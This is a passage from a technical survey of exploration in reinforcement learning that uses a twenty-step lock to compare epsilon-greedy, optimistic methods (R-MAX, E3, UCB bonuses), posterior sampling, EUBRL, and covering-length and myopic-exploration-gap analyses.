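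In the twenty-step lock, the last correct press determines the ratio:

| Policy that collects the data | Chance of making the last correct press | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1), correct presses greedy | 36% | 2.8 |
| Uniformly random | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 10⁶ |
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1), quitting greedy everywhere | about 10⁻²⁶ | about 10²⁶ |
| Always quits | 0 | infinite |

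*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a number of samples proportional to the ratio C* is enough to find a near-optimal policy. If C* is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can't calculate C* exactly, because the formula contains the best policy, which the agent is trying to find.

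Choosing a better data-collecting policy in advance has limited benefit. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that for any fixed policy, some MDPs with S states, A actions and episodes of length H require on the order of A^min(S−1, H) episodes to learn a near-optimal policy. This holds even if the designer starts from a policy that is already almost optimal. An agent that adjusts its behaviour as the data come in can do this with polynomially many episodes.

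### What a neural network does with the gaps

A table of Q-values leaves an untried pair at its initial value, but a neural network shares weights across many pairs. Every update therefore also changes the estimates for untried pairs, with no data to constrain those changes.

Suppose a robot has pushed an object with forces of 1 and 2 and earned rewards of 0.2 and 0.4. A straight line through these points predicts a reward of 1.0 for a force of 5, which the robot has never tried and which might break the object. The greedy action is now the one the robot has no evidence for. Neural networks extrapolate less predictably, but the maximum in the Q-learning update still selects their overestimates. *SMAC* (2026) describes the resulting loop in fixed datasets: an overestimate at an untried action enters the update for an earlier state-action pair, raises that estimate too, and makes the policy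 favour the untried action even more.

The greedy policy can also change quickly. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that a single update on 32 transitions changes the greedy action in a significant proportion of all states. If the agent acts on its new choices, it soon finds out which were mistakes.

### Learning from another agent's data

Ostrovski and colleagues tested how much this correction matters. They based their design on a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled the movement developed normal vision. Ostrovski and colleagues trained two networks on identical batches of data in the same order. The active agent chose the actions that produced the data, while the passive agent only learned from the results. Both networks used Double-DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, and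 differed only in their random initial weights.

Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally did far worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about twelve games, the passive network strongly overestimated some of its values, and the errors kept growing.

In a harsher test, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained network and then learned from data that the frozen original kept producing. Its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games. Self-reinforcing overestimates explain only part of this. When the researchers computed the passive agent's updates from the active agent's values, the overestimation disappeared but most of the performance gap remained. The copied network's performance collapsed even when it was trained only to predict the total rewards in the data, because its predictions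 were good for the actions the original usually took but bad for the rest.

Better coverage helped the passive agent. It came closer to the active agent when the active agent used a higher ε, because the data then included more non-greedy actions. When 10–20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it vanished. This favours epsilon-greedy, whose random actions supply data one step away from the usual path. But the active agents had already found the rewards in these games, so the experiment mainly concerns the second bracket in Lobel and Parr's bound, where a plan looks better than it is, and does not test whether an agent can find a distant reward.

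Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) confirmed the effect and refined the explanation in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*. In 55 Atari games, the passive agent played 10% of the episodes and both agents learned from the same data, but the passive agent still did significantly worse. Both agents had the same coverage, so the cause had to be the mismatch between the data and the passive agent's own behaviour. The researchers also trained groups of ten different agents on shared data. Each member again produced only 10% of the data, but members did better on average than the passive agent, probably because the group covered more states and actions.

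Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, extended the test to DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. Passive agents did worse in many of the 31 robotics and game tasks, though in a few they matched the active agent or learned faster. In a simple maze, the active agent's data covered the places on its final route a median of 650 times. The median was 54.5 for a passive agent with access to all the data from the start and 37 for one that received it in the original order. Both passive agents drifted into states for which their models had little training data, and neither reached the goal.

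Training the passive agent on only the later, more skilled half of the active agent's data made it perform worse, because that half covered fewer states. Letting the passive agent collect about 10% of the data generally restored its performance. An average of under 6% was enough when it collected data only after its model's errors rose. Data from an agent that sought out states where its models disagreed also helped on most tasks. On two of the hardest tasks, too much of this data was irrelevant to the goal. On one of those two, a four-legged running task, rewarding the data-collecting agent for both novelty and task success worked better.

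## How does optimism lead an agent to what it does not know?

An optimistic agent fills the gaps in its model with high values, so its ordinary planning leads it to investigate them. An agent that fills them with zeros may never do so. Optimistic algorithms differ mainly in how high they set the initial values and when they lower them.

### Starting every estimate high

The simplest method changes only the initial estimates. In the lock with costs, Q-learning with zero initial estimates and ε = 0.1 took about 5.5 × 10²⁴ episodes to succeed. Suppose instead that every estimate starts at 1, the step size is still 0.5, and the agent always takes the greedy action (ε = 0). The first time it presses the wrong button in a state, the estimate for that button falls from 1 to 0.5. The estimate for the correct button never falls below its true value, which is at least 0.98, so the agent never presses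 that wrong button again. The lock has one wrong button in each of its twenty states, and the agent fails exactly twenty times.

The agent presses all twenty wrong buttons even if it is lucky. When it happens to press the correct button first, its estimate for that button falls to 0.9995. The estimate for the untried button is still 1, so that button becomes the greedy action on the next visit.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (Wen and Van Roy, 2013) makes the same comparison on a chain of S states where a wrong action moves the agent one step back. Epsilon-greedy needs 2^(S−1) episodes on average to find the reward when value estimates start at 0, but regret can grow only linearly with S when they start at 1.

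A design can also be optimistic without being described that way. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) ran Q-learning on small grids with obstacles, where every step has the same cost and the agent minimises the total. In one grid, the estimate for the starting state became optimal after 0.17 seconds with ε = 0, 0.25 seconds with ε = 0.5 and 1.28 seconds with purely random actions. From these times alone, exploration appears unhelpful.

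The agent with ε = 0 explored systematically because of its initial values, as in the goal tasks where Koenig and Simmons penalised every action. Every state-action pair outside the goal starts with the same estimated cost, c, and the first try raises it to c + 1, so untried actions have lower estimates. This works for any c until the agent finds the goal. If c is zero, it is also below every true cost, so untried actions can still have lower estimates after the agent finds its first path, and it can discover a shorter one.

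The greedy agent's advantage depended on the layout. In one of the grids, it found the goal after 1,602 actions, while the random agent took about 45,000. In a grid without obstacles, the random agent was slightly faster, with about 1,640 actions against 2,131. The greedy agent also left much of the grid without correct estimates. In the first grid, its estimates never became correct for every state, while with ε = 0.9 they always did. That matters if something pushes the agent off its route. When one move in a thousand went astray, the greedy version's paths ranged from 64 to 27,731 steps, while the longest path with ε = 0.25 took 66.

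High initial values have a second weakness when rewards are random: a few unlucky results can lower the estimate of a good action so far that the agent abandons it. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2. Both estimates start at 10, and the step size is 0.5. If the second action gives nothing on its first four tries, which happens in 41% of runs, its estimate falls to 0.625. The first action's estimate never drops below 1, so the agent never tries the second again. When rewards are random, an agent needs to stay optimistic about each action until it has enough data on it.

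### E3: separate plans for exploring and exploiting

Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that an agent can learn near-optimal behaviour in any MDP in polynomial time. Their algorithm, Explicit Explore or Exploit (E3), counts a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate the results accurately. In any other state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often, which Kearns and Singh call balanced wandering.

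Balanced wandering would be almost useless on its own. In the lock without costs, the agent would press the two buttons equally often in each state. Half of its episodes would reach the second state, a quarter the third, and so on. It would first open the lock after about 524,000 episodes on average, only twice as fast as random play.

E3 avoids this by planning. When the agent reaches a known state, it builds a model of the known states and merges everything else into one extra state. It then computes two plans. The exploitation plan maximises reward and treats the extra state as worthless. The exploration plan ignores ordinary rewards and maximises the chance of reaching the extra state. If the exploitation plan is close to the best achievable value, the agent follows it, and otherwise it follows the exploration plan. (The basic version needs to know the best achievable value in advance,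 but Kearns and Singh show how to remove this requirement.)

On the lock, the first state becomes known once the agent has pressed each button there. From then on, the exploration plan takes the agent through that state to the next unknown one on every attempt, instead of on half of them.

### R-MAX on the twenty-step lock

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) replaced the two plans with one. Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted an algorithm that would also work in games, where an opponent can stop the agent from carrying out an exploration plan. Researchers had used optimism for years, including in Sutton's Dyna and Kaelbling's interval exploration, but Brafman and Tennenholtz noted that a standard survey still listed it under ad hoc techniques, and they set out to justify it formally.

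R-MAX starts with a model in which every state-action pair gives the maximum reward, R_max, and leads to an imaginary state where every action gives R_max forever. The agent computes the best plan in this model and follows it. When it has tried a pair often enough, it replaces that pair's entry in the model with what it observed and plans again.

The lock is deterministic, so one try is enough to learn what a button does. With R_max = 1, an unknown button in the first state is worth 20 in the model, 1 for each of the twenty steps. The agent presses one of the two buttons. If it is wrong, the episode ends, the button's value drops to 0, and the agent presses the other one next time. If it is right, the agent moves to the second state, where both buttons are unknown and each is worth 19. In the next episode, the untried button in the first state is still worth 20, more than the correct one,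 so the agent presses it and fails.

Every failed episode thus ends with a wrong button that the agent had never pressed before, so the agent can fail at most 20 times. The total regret is 19.79, however long the agent plays. On a forty-step lock, the agent would fail at most 40 times, while random play would need about a trillion episodes to open it.

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) gives a looser, general bound: R-MAX needs at most S × A × H steps in a deterministic MDP. For the lock this is 800 steps, or SA = 40 full episodes, because each episode either follows an optimal plan or includes a state-action pair the agent has never tried, and there are 40 pairs. The lock takes only half as many episodes because 20 of the pairs are correct presses, which the agent learns without losing an episode.

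If the effect of an action can also depend on the step number, the agent has to learn each state separately at each step. *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs* (2022) then bounds the number of episodes by the number of reachable combinations of state, action and step, which is at most SAH. Each state of the lock occurs at only one step, so this bound is also 40.

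R-MAX needs a value for R_max, and the agent can stop exploring if that value is too low. Suppose the designer sets R_max to 0.001 in the lock with costs. Once the agent knows the first eleven correct presses, reaching the next unknown button costs 0.011, but that button's value in the model is only 0.009. From then on, the agent always quits at the first press. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggested raising R_max whenever the agent sees a larger reward, though they said this needed a more rigorous justification. It would not help here, because the agent never sees a reward larger than R_max.

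Random outcomes make R-MAX far slower. To guarantee accurate estimates, Brafman and Tennenholtz require about (4SHR_max/error)³ tries of each pair, where the error is in reward per step. A random task the size of the lock would need 4 × 10¹⁵ tries of each pair for an error of 0.01. The number is polynomial in every quantity but too large to use in practice. Rao and Whiteson, who proposed a variant called V-MAX, report that R-MAX performs poorly even with a practical threshold, because its early exploration in each state is random. Until a pair passes the threshold, the agent ignores what it has already seen there.

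### Why an optimistic plan is either good or informative

The proof for R-MAX rests on a short chain of inequalities. Let π̂ be the agent's plan, π* the best policy, V the true value of a policy and V̂ its value in the optimistic model. Let p be the probability that the plan reaches an unknown pair during an episode, and V_max the largest possible value in the model. If the known part of the model is exact, then

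$$V^{\hat\pi}\;\ge\;\hat V^{\hat\pi}-p\,V_{\max}\;\ge\;\hat V^{\pi^*}-p\,V_{\max}\;\ge\;V^{\pi^*}-p\,V_{\max}.$$

The first step holds because the model matches the real environment until the agent reaches an unknown pair. The second holds because π̂ is the best policy in the model, and the third because a policy's value in the model is never lower than its true value. So π̂ either is nearly optimal or reaches an unknown pair fairly often.

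This limits the number of bad episodes. If V_max is 1 and a plan is at least 0.1 worse than the best policy, the plan has at least a 10% chance of reaching an unknown pair. If each of forty pairs needs 100 tries, the agent can try unknown pairs at most 4,000 times, so the expected number of episodes this bad is at most 40,000.

In terms of Lobel and Parr's bound, optimism keeps the model from undervaluing the best policy, so the only error left is the kind that the agent's own experience corrects.

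Kearns and Singh start their argument with the best policy. If that policy earns nearly all its reward in known states, the agent can find an equally good plan within those states. If not, the policy must leave the known states with some minimum probability, and the agent's exploration plan can leave them at least as often as the best policy does.

The second idea is that a high value at a distant pair has to change what the agent does at the start. Suppose an agent adds a bonus for rarely tried buttons only when it chooses its next button, and leaves the bonus out of its value updates. In the lock without costs, this agent behaves exactly as in balanced wandering and needs about 524,000 episodes. R-MAX does better because value iteration backs up the high value of an unknown button through all the earlier states. If the thirteenth state contains an untried button, all twelve presses leading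 to it gain value.

### Bonuses that shrink with each visit

R-MAX treats each state-action pair as either known or unknown. Later algorithms lower their optimism a little after every visit, as UCB1 does in a bandit. UCRL2 considers every set of transition probabilities that is plausible given the data, and plans with the most favourable one. If an action has moved the agent forward in six of ten tries, UCRL2 might plan as if it worked 90% of the time. UCBVI plans with the observed frequencies and adds a bonus to each Q-value. It has a better regret bound because it needs a margin of error for only one number, the average value of the next state, instead of for a whole distribution over S states.

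Both algorithms store a transition table with S²AH entries. With 1,000 states, ten actions and twenty steps, that is 200 million numbers. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* shows that Q-learning can do nearly as well with a table of SAH entries, or 200,000. It keeps a separate estimate for each step h of the episode and starts all of them at H, the highest possible total if each reward is at most 1. The agent always takes the greedy action and then updates

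$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,Q_h(s,a)+\alpha_t\left[r+V_{h+1}(s')+b_t\right],$$

$$b_t=c\sqrt{\frac{H^3\iota}{t}},\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t}.$$

Here t is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s at step h, and V_{h+1}(s′) is the highest estimate in the next state, capped at H. The bonus b_t contains a constant c and a logarithmic factor ι = ln(SAT/p), where T is the total number of steps and p is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. The update includes the bonus, which raises the estimate for this pair and, on later visits, the estimates for the pairs that lead to it.

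The step size matters as much as the bonus. A step size of 1/t would give a plain average of all the results so far, including early ones that used next-state values still close to H. These outdated values would pass from step to step, and the regret could grow exponentially with H. With a step size of (H+1)/(H+t), the first update replaces the initial estimate completely, and later updates favour recent results. For H = 20 and many visits, the most recent tenth of the visits carries about 89% of the weight, compared with 10% in a plain average.

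| Algorithm | Where the optimism enters | Regret bound, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | transition probabilities | √(H⁴S²AT) or larger |
| UCBVI | Q-values from a model | √(H²SAT) |
| Q-learning with the bonus above | Q-learning update | √(H⁴SAT) |
| Q-learning with a variance-based bonus | Q-learning update | √(H³SAT) |
| Any algorithm, worst case | | at least √(H²SAT) |

The variance-based bonus shrinks faster where the value of the next state varies little, which reduces Q-learning's bound by a factor of √H and leaves it within another factor of √H of the lower bound. Doubling the length of the lock doubles H and S, so the √(H³SAT) bound rises fourfold. For epsilon-greedy with zero initial estimates, the lower bound of A^(H/2) rises from 2¹⁰ to 2²⁰, about a thousandfold.

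These bounds describe long runs. The bound for the variance-based bonus has an extra term of √(H⁹S³A³), which for a task the size of the lock is larger than the main term until about 10¹¹ steps. With c = 1, p = 0.05 and a million steps, the simple bonus starts at about 405 in a task where no total reward can exceed 20, and it falls below 1 only after 164,000 tries of the same state-action pair. The bonus is this large because it has to cover random outcomes in any MDP, while the lock needs only one try per button.

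Langford gives the corresponding results for sample complexity. E3 needs on the order of S²A exploratory actions. Delayed Q-learning achieves the SA bound mentioned with the keylock MDPs, but its bound scales worse with the horizon and the required accuracy. No algorithm can do better than SA in general, which is unsurprising because even a table for the policy has that many entries.

A bound that grows with S doesn't help when a task has more states than an agent could visit. Wen and Van Roy extend optimism to value functions that share information between states. Their algorithm, optimistic constraint propagation, keeps every candidate function that fits the data and values each action by the highest estimate any of them allows. In a deterministic task where one candidate is exactly right, the number of suboptimal episodes depends on the complexity of the set of candidates, not on S. If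 the candidates are weighted sums of fixed features, the number of suboptimal episodes grows linearly with the number of features.

A wrong generalisation can turn an optimistic estimate into a pessimistic one. Osband and colleagues also object that the method does not suit random environments and is very sensitive to whether the set of candidate functions includes the true one. Wen and Van Roy found that it far outperformed a standard method on a pendulum with small random disturbances, but such small disturbances are only a mild test of the objection about randomness.

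### Holding one random belief for a whole episode

An agent can also explore randomly without dithering. In posterior sampling, the agent keeps a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. At the start of each episode, it samples one MDP from this distribution, computes the best policy for it, and follows that policy until the episode ends. It then updates the distribution with what it observed. This is Thompson sampling applied to whole policies instead of single actions.

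Deep Sea shows why the agent should keep the same sampled world for a whole episode. Suppose an agent in a 20 × 20 grid knows which button moves it right in every cell, but thinks the chest is equally likely to contain treasure or a bomb. Half the time it draws a world with treasure, goes right twenty times and opens the chest, so it takes two episodes on average to reach the chest. If it drew a new world at every step, it would need to draw treasure twenty times in a row, which happens about once in a million episodes. Osband and colleagues criticise a 1998 algorithm by Dearden and colleagues because it samples again at every step and so does not explore deeply.

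An agent that also has to learn what the buttons do still makes progress along the diagonal whenever it draws treasure. For N = 50, it reaches the chest in at most about 51 episodes on average, twice as many as an agent that always heads right.

Maintaining a distribution over whole MDPs is impractical in large tasks, so Osband and colleagues randomise the value function instead. Their method, randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), adds random noise to the data before fitting the Q-values, then acts greedily on those values for an entire episode. The noise averages out where the agent has plenty of data. Where data is scarce, the fitted values vary widely between episodes and are sometimes high enough to draw the agent there. Osband and colleagues found that RLSVI was dramatically more efficient than dithering on Deep Sea. It also worked when the value function was a weighted sum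 of features instead of a table.

They prove that the table version has an expected regret of order H√(SAHK) after K episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Since T = KH, this equals √(H²SAT). The comparison with the optimistic bounds is inexact because this bound averages over a distribution of MDPs, while the optimistic bounds hold for the worst MDP.

### When optimism explores too much

A separate bonus for each state-action pair can add up to far more than the agent's uncertainty about a whole route. Suppose a route has twenty steps and the agent's estimate for each is off by about 1, independently of the others. The errors partly cancel, so the total is typically off by about √20, or 4.5. An optimistic agent that adds a bonus of 1 at each step adds 20 to its estimate of the route, and it will keep trying the route long after the data have made such a high value implausible. In a posterior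 sample the errors partly cancel as well, so the total varies by about 4.5. Osband and colleagues use this kind of argument in favour of randomised values. They acknowledge that an optimistic algorithm could do about as well if it combined its uncertainties properly, but computing it is often intractable.

*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* compares algorithms on the worst possible MDP. On easier MDPs, optimism can lead to far more regret than necessary. *Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (2021) constructs an MDP with deterministic transitions where every algorithm in a broad optimistic class has regret of at least order S log(1/δ)/Δ, where δ is the chance that the algorithm's upper estimates fail and Δ measures how much worse the suboptimal choices are. After enough episodes, regret of order log(K)/Δ is possible, so if the designer sets δ to 1/K, the optimistic algorithms have about S times more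 regret than necessary. This is a single constructed example, and the better rate applies only in the long run, but it shows that optimism is not always close to the best possible.

Optimism and posterior sampling both explore inefficiently in some tasks. Suppose one of 1,000 doors hides a prize, and a notice board shows which one. The agent knows that reading the board earns no reward. In every world it considers possible, the best action is to open some door, so neither an optimistic nor a sampling agent ever reads the board. Each opens about 500 doors on average before finding the prize. An agent that planned for the value of information would read the board first. Osband and colleagues call the general policy that plans this way the gold standard, but computing it takes exponential time.

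### EUBRL

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, changed how the bonus enters the reward. The usual approach adds it to the estimated reward. With little data, though, the estimated reward is itself unreliable, and its errors spread to other states through the value updates. EUBRL (epistemic uncertainty directed Bayesian reinforcement learning) instead uses a weighted average:

$$r_{\text{EUBRL}}=(1-P_U)\,\hat r+P_U\,E,\qquad P_U=\frac{E}{E_{\max}}.$$

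E measures how uncertain the agent is about a pair because of limited data, and E_max is its highest possible value. Suppose E is 1/√n after n tries and E_max is 1. After four tries, the agent multiplies the estimated reward by 0.5 and adds 0.25. After a hundred tries, it multiplies the estimate by 0.9 and adds 0.01.

Ma and Lee prove a regret bound of order √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 for tasks that continue indefinitely with a discount factor γ. The bound matches the lower bound once T exceeds about S³A/(1 − γ), which is 320,000 steps for twenty states, two actions and γ = 0.95. They also prove the first sample complexity result in this setting that matches the lower bound when the agent must reach each state through its own actions.

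Their experiments include two small standard tasks, Chain and Loop, each with 500 runs of 1,000 steps. Chain has five states and random transitions, and this version of Loop has two deterministic loops.

| Algorithm | Type | Reward on Chain | Reward on Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUBRL | uncertainty-weighted reward | 3,473 | 395 |
| BEB | added bonus | 3,430 | 386 |
| R-MAX | optimistic model | 3,090 | 394 |
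| PSRL | posterior sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| Mean-MDP | no bonus | 3,078 | 233 |

EUBRL leads only slightly on Chain, where two other bonus methods scored 3,465 and 3,462, within the margin of error. R-MAX almost ties EUBRL on Loop, where one try is enough to learn each state-action pair, but falls behind when the number of loops increases. The agent without a bonus does worst on both tasks.

On Deep Sea, most methods solved the deterministic version, but posterior sampling scaled poorly as the grid grew. Ma and Lee think it samples too often and keeps exploring when it has nearly found the best policy. This weakens the practical case for posterior sampling, at least on a task where one try shows what an action does. In a harder version with random rewards and transitions, EUBRL solved every run when set to explore more.

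They also designed LazyChain, where the agent starts in the middle of a row and receives a penalty of 1 for most moves. The reward at the left end just offsets the penalties for getting there, while the reward at the right end exceeds them. Doing nothing carries no penalty, so an agent that looks only a few steps ahead stays put. EUBRL consistently solved this task more often and with less data than the other methods.

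EUBRL still depends on what the agent believes at the start. Ma and Lee construct a two-action bandit in which the agent starts out nearly certain of a wrong belief. The bonus is then too small to make the agent test that belief, and with high probability the agent keeps choosing the worse action indefinitely. Some measures of uncertainty can cause a similar failure in deterministic tasks. If the agent judges its uncertainty by how much the observed rewards vary, identical rewards can bring the bonus close to zero before the agent has explored enough.

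## Which dynamics and rewards make random exploration sufficient?

An optimistic agent can plan a route to whatever it hasn't tried. An epsilon-greedy agent succeeds only if random actions can take it everywhere that matters or rewards lead it there in short steps. Liu and Brunskill identified when the dynamics, meaning where each action leads, are sufficient on their own, and later work also considered the rewards.

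### Covering length

Liu and Brunskill analyse explore-then-commit. Its random phase is complete once the agent has tried every action in every state, so they measure a task by its covering length, the number of steps the agent needs to visit every state-action pair at least once with probability at least 1/2, wherever it starts. Even-Dar and Mansour proved in 2003 that Q-learning's estimates become accurate after a number of steps polynomial in the covering length. Random exploration is therefore enough when its covering length is polynomial.

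The covering length of random play is about 2.8 million steps on the twenty-step lock, but under 2,000 in a twenty-state corridor where a wrong action sets the agent back only one step.

Liu and Brunskill bound the covering length L of random play by

$$L\;\le\;8A\ln(4SA)\left(\frac{2\ln(2/\phi_{\min})}{\ln\frac{2}{2-\lambda}}+1\right)\sum_{s}\frac{1}{\phi(s)}.$$

Here φ(s) is the share of time that a random walker spends in state s in the long run, known as the stationary distribution, and φ_min is the smallest share. The sum is large if the walker hardly ever visits some state. The number λ reflects how quickly the walker forgets where it started. It is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, the matrix

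$$\mathcal{L}=I-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Phi^{1/2}P\,\Phi^{-1/2}+\Phi^{-1/2}P^{\top}\Phi^{1/2}\right),$$

where P holds the walker's transition probabilities and Φ has the shares φ(s) on its diagonal.

A small λ means that the state space has a bottleneck. The Cheeger constant h measures how narrow it is. Each way of splitting the states into two groups gives a chance that a walker in the less-visited group leaves it at the next step, and h is the lowest such chance over all splits. Since λ is at least h²/2 and at most of order h, 1/λ is polynomial exactly when 1/h is. Two rooms of 10 × 10 cells with a single doorway between them have h = 1/400, because the walker must be in the one of the room's 100 cells that is next to the doorway and pick the one right direction out of four. The doorway slows exploration but doesn't make the time exponential.

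Liu and Brunskill assume a good long-run distribution, but they argue that this does not assume the conclusion, because their result holds for a finite number of steps. λ connects the long-run distribution to those finite steps. If k₀ is the large bracket in the formula, then within k₀ steps the walker visits any given state s with probability at least φ(s)/2, wherever it starts. Repeating such blocks of steps gives enough visits to s to try every action there, and adding up over all states gives the bound.

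The bound is very loose. For the corridor of twenty states, it is 39 million steps, over 20,000 times the true figure. But it grows polynomially, as the true figure does, and doubling the corridor's length multiplies it by about 22. By contrast, if a wrong action sends the agent back to the start, the sum over states alone grows from 1.6 million for twenty states to 1.6 trillion for forty.

### Grid worlds, Taxi and Pong

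φ and λ are hard to calculate for a large task, so Liu and Brunskill also give a condition that a designer can check by inspection. A task has locally symmetric actions if, for any two states, the actions that lead from one to the other can be paired one-to-one with the actions that lead back, with equal probabilities in each pair. A random walk on such a task is the same as a random walk on an undirected graph. Every state has the same number of actions, so the walker spends 1/S of its time in each of the S states. If the moves are also deterministic and every state is reachable, no bottleneck can be narrower than one action in one state, so 1/λ is also polynomial.

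Most grid worlds qualify, because the agent can undo a step right with a step left, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. In Taxi, a standard test task, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid collects a passenger at one of four marked places and delivers them to another. This task qualifies if the taxi can undo a pickup by setting the passenger down again. (Liu and Brunskill write "not invertible" here, but the symmetry requires the opposite.) The lock doesn't qualify, because no button takes the agent from the start back to the state where it made its mistake.

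Liu and Brunskill's bound is consistent with Whitehead's result that a random walk can take exponentially long even when the agent can undo every action. The bound is polynomial in the number of states, which can itself grow exponentially with depth. In a symmetric task, random actions can lead away from the goal more often than towards it only if there are more states farther out. If 55% of moves lead away, each level has about 22% more states than the one before, and the hundredth level has several hundred million times as many as the first. Whitehead's robot has this problem because there are far more ways to assemble an engine incorrectly than correctly.

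Pong is one of the easier Atari games for epsilon-greedy agents, but it has locally symmetric actions only after heavy simplification. Liu and Brunskill describe the game by a single number, the angle at which the ball last came towards the player. The player can produce any return angle by choosing where the ball hits the paddle. Liu and Brunskill assume that the opponent always answers a given return angle with the same angle. If one hit changes the incoming angle from 30° to 50°, another can then change it back. The argument leaves out the ball's speed and the edges of the field. It also treats each return as one action, while a real agent chooses many paddle movements between hits. They present the argument only as an intuition for why Pong is easy.

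### Why short routes are not enough

Many guarantees for optimistic algorithms assume that a task has a finite diameter, which is the average time the best route takes between the two states that are farthest apart. When the goal in the corridor with resets is twenty steps away, the diameter is only 20, but random play takes about two million steps to reach the goal.

Liu and Brunskill see the same structure in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is notoriously hard for epsilon-greedy agents. The player explores a series of rooms full of traps and returns to a starting point after each death. Pong and Enduro, a racing game, also restart, but from points spread more evenly over the states the player can be in, so a restart doesn't undo a long sequence of progress.

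Random exploration also works if the agent's choice of action has little effect on which state comes next. Liu and Brunskill prove a covering length of order DSA ln(SA) for tasks with diameter D where every action leads to nearly the same distribution over next states as the average action. Their example is a robot arm that can pick up a cup in several ways, which all end with the cup in the hand but earn different rewards. But the differences between next-state distributions must be tiny for the theorem to apply. With D = 20, an action can redirect at most 1% of the next-state probability.

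### The myopic exploration gap

All these conditions ignore rewards, so they can't distinguish a lock that pays only at the end from one that pays for every correct press. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, define a measure that depends on both dynamics and rewards. They call it the myopic exploration gap, α. ("Myopic exploration" is their name for dithering, and α here has nothing to do with the step size in Q-learning.)

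Every greedy policy π has its own gap. Let b be the epsilon-greedy version of π, which collects the data, and let d_h(s,a) be the probability that a policy takes action a in state s at step h. For a task with a table of states and actions, the gap is

$$\alpha(\pi)=\max_{\pi',\;c\ge 1}\;\frac{V^{\pi'}-V^{\pi}}{\sqrt{c}}$$

subject to, for every state, action and step,

$$d_h^{\pi'}(s,a)\le c\,d_h^{\,b}(s,a)\quad\text{and}\quad d_h^{\pi}(s,a)\le c\,d_h^{\,b}(s,a).$$

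The numerator is the advantage of another policy π′ over the current one. The exploration radius c is a coverage ratio of the kind defined earlier, measuring how much more often π′ visits its state-action pairs than the exploring agent does. So α is large if a clearly better policy exists and the agent's random actions often take it to the state-action pairs that policy would visit.

The rival can be any better policy, since the agent only needs to discover a better one to give up a bad one. A small improvement nearby can have a larger α than a big one far away.

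Suppose an agent with ε = 0.1 faces the lock without costs. If its greedy action is wrong in all twenty states, only policies that open the lock are better, and the agent opens it with probability 0.05²⁰ per episode, so c ≈ 10²⁶ and α ≈ 10⁻¹³. If only the last greedy action is wrong, the agent opens the lock in 1.9% of episodes, so c is 53 and α is 0.14.

Dann and colleagues prove that the agent follows bad policies for only about

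$$\frac{H^2 d}{\alpha^2}$$

episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where α is the smallest gap among those policies. The total reward in an episode must lie between 0 and 1. The number d (the Bellman eluder dimension) measures how many different ways the agent's value estimates can be wrong, and for a table it is about SA, or 40 for the lock. The agent refits its Q-values to all its data before each episode, and the functions it fits must be able to represent the true values.

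The square is there because detecting a difference of size Δ between two noisy averages takes about 1/Δ² samples. If only one episode in c is relevant to the comparison, detecting the difference takes about c/Δ² episodes, which equals 1/α².

The dependence on α can't be improved. Dann and colleagues construct tasks where epsilon-greedy needs at least on the order of S/α² episodes. In the basic version, the agent can leave a chain at once for a safe total reward of 1/8, or stay to the end for a reward of 1 with probability 3/8. It starts with one sample of every state-action pair. If the sample of the final reward is 0, leaving looks better at every step, and the agent can correct the estimate only by getting through the whole chain on exploratory draws.

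The paper shows that for epsilon-greedy, even in the worst case, α is at least (ε/A)^(H/2) times the policy's shortfall from the best policy. It inverts the corresponding limit on the exploration radius, writing c ≤ (ε/A)^H. The limit should be (A/ε)^H, because that is what the proof shows and c can't be less than 1.

Optimistic algorithms have better guarantees. Dann and colleagues compare their bound with one for an optimistic algorithm called GOLF. The two bounds depend on H and d in the same way, but GOLF's has the shortfall where theirs has α. However, GOLF's planning step usually takes too much computation to be practical. An epsilon-greedy agent only has to fit its Q-values by least squares, and practical methods for that exist even with large neural networks.

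### Three grid worlds

Dann and colleagues illustrate the role of rewards with three versions of a grid world that share the same layout and best policy. The agent has H = 13 steps, just enough to walk directly from the start to the goal.

In the sparse version, only the goal gives a reward. A policy that goes the wrong way from the start has no better neighbours, since changing a few of its actions still earns nothing. Its gap is ½(ε/A)^(H/2).

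The helpful version adds a breadcrumb reward every B steps along the shortest path, each worth 1/(2H) the first time the agent reaches it. Every suboptimal policy misses at least one breadcrumb or the goal, and the agent can reach the next one by changing at most B actions. The gap is then at least (1/(2H))(ε/A)^(B/2), so the exponent depends on the distance between rewards rather than the length of the whole route.

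In the distracting version, the breadcrumbs lead to a corner away from the goal, and the agent learns to follow them just as easily. Once it collects them all, it can only improve by going to the goal instead, which takes a completely different sequence of actions. The gap is then as small as in the sparse version.

With four actions, ε = 0.1 and B = 2, the numbers are:

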